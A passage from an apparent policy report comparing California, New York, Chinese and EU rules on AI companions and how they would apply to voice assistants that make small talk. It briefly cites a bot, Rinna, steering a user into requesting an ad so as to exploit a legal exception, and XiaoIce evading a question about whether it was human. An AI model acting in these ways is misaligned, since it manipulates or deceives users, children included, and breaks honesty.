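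That choice is awkward for a kitchen speaker because the law relies on age information from an operating system or app store, which may identify the account's owner but not the person speaking. A maker that can't tell who is speaking may have to apply the children's limits to the whole family. The widower who likes to talk about football would then have to show that he is an adult before his assistant could remember which team he supports.

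SB 1119 also requires clear labels on advertising shown to children and restricts ads within their chats, but it makes an exception for recommendations that a user explicitly requests. Rinna's cookie coupon shows how a bot might exploit this exception, because Rinna itself supplied the wording of the request.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, such as the reminder to take a break every three hours, and sets no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1, but the replacements start on July 1. Children in California may therefore have fewer specific protections for those six months than they have now, although the suicide protocol stays in force.

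### New York's two definitions

Under Article 47, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), New York's older law counts a system as an AI companion only if it remembers earlier interactions to personalize later ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader because it doesn't require memory or unprompted questions.

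Article 47 also exempts systems that are "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A speaker sold for timers and shopping lists could qualify, but advertising the assistant's warmth and sense of humor would weaken the maker's case for the exemption.

Article 48 removes most of this room for argument for systems used by minors. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28. According to New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), it covers any generative AI system that has a natural language interface, including one that works by sound, and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The exemptions for customer service and efficiency tools apply only if the system cannot respond on other topics. Adding open-domain small talk lets an assistant respond on other topics,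 so it forfeits these exemptions far more clearly than it does California's. An assistant that uses only prewritten lines may fall outside the law, because it isn't generative.

The forbidden features are ones that make small talk lively. With minors, a covered system may not present opinions as its own, flatter the user, suggest that it has human emotions or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Alexa's teasing of the Yankees could count as a personal opinion. Before offering these features, the maker has to check that the user isn't a minor, and it can't rely on the user's claim to be an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

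One prohibition in New York's text could make children less safe. It bars the system from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. If a teenager hints at suicide on Monday and says goodbye on Tuesday, the assistant may not be allowed to connect the two. California's law avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's text has no such exception, though the attorney general can issue regulations that might clarify this.

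### China and the European Union

China's measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). That description excludes a weather request and probably covers a nightly talk about the user's loneliness, but much of an assistant's small talk falls between these cases. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal that the definitions need refining, and propose adding a list of covered services to the general wording.

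The Chinese rules come closest to regulating how providers measure success. According to Just Security's summary, Article 8 bars providers from catering to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent or their real relationships suffer. A team that rewards its software for turns per session would have to show that it wasn't catering to users in this way. Providers also can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent before offering other humanlike services to a child under 14.

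The EU's duty is much simpler. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Most adults who speak to Alexa know it is an AI, but a four-year-old, or a visitor who hears a natural voice from the next room, may not. XiaoIce told the man who asked whether it was human that he would find out by chatting more, an answer that would be hard to reconcile with this duty. The duty does not limit how long a system keeps people talking once they know it is an AI.
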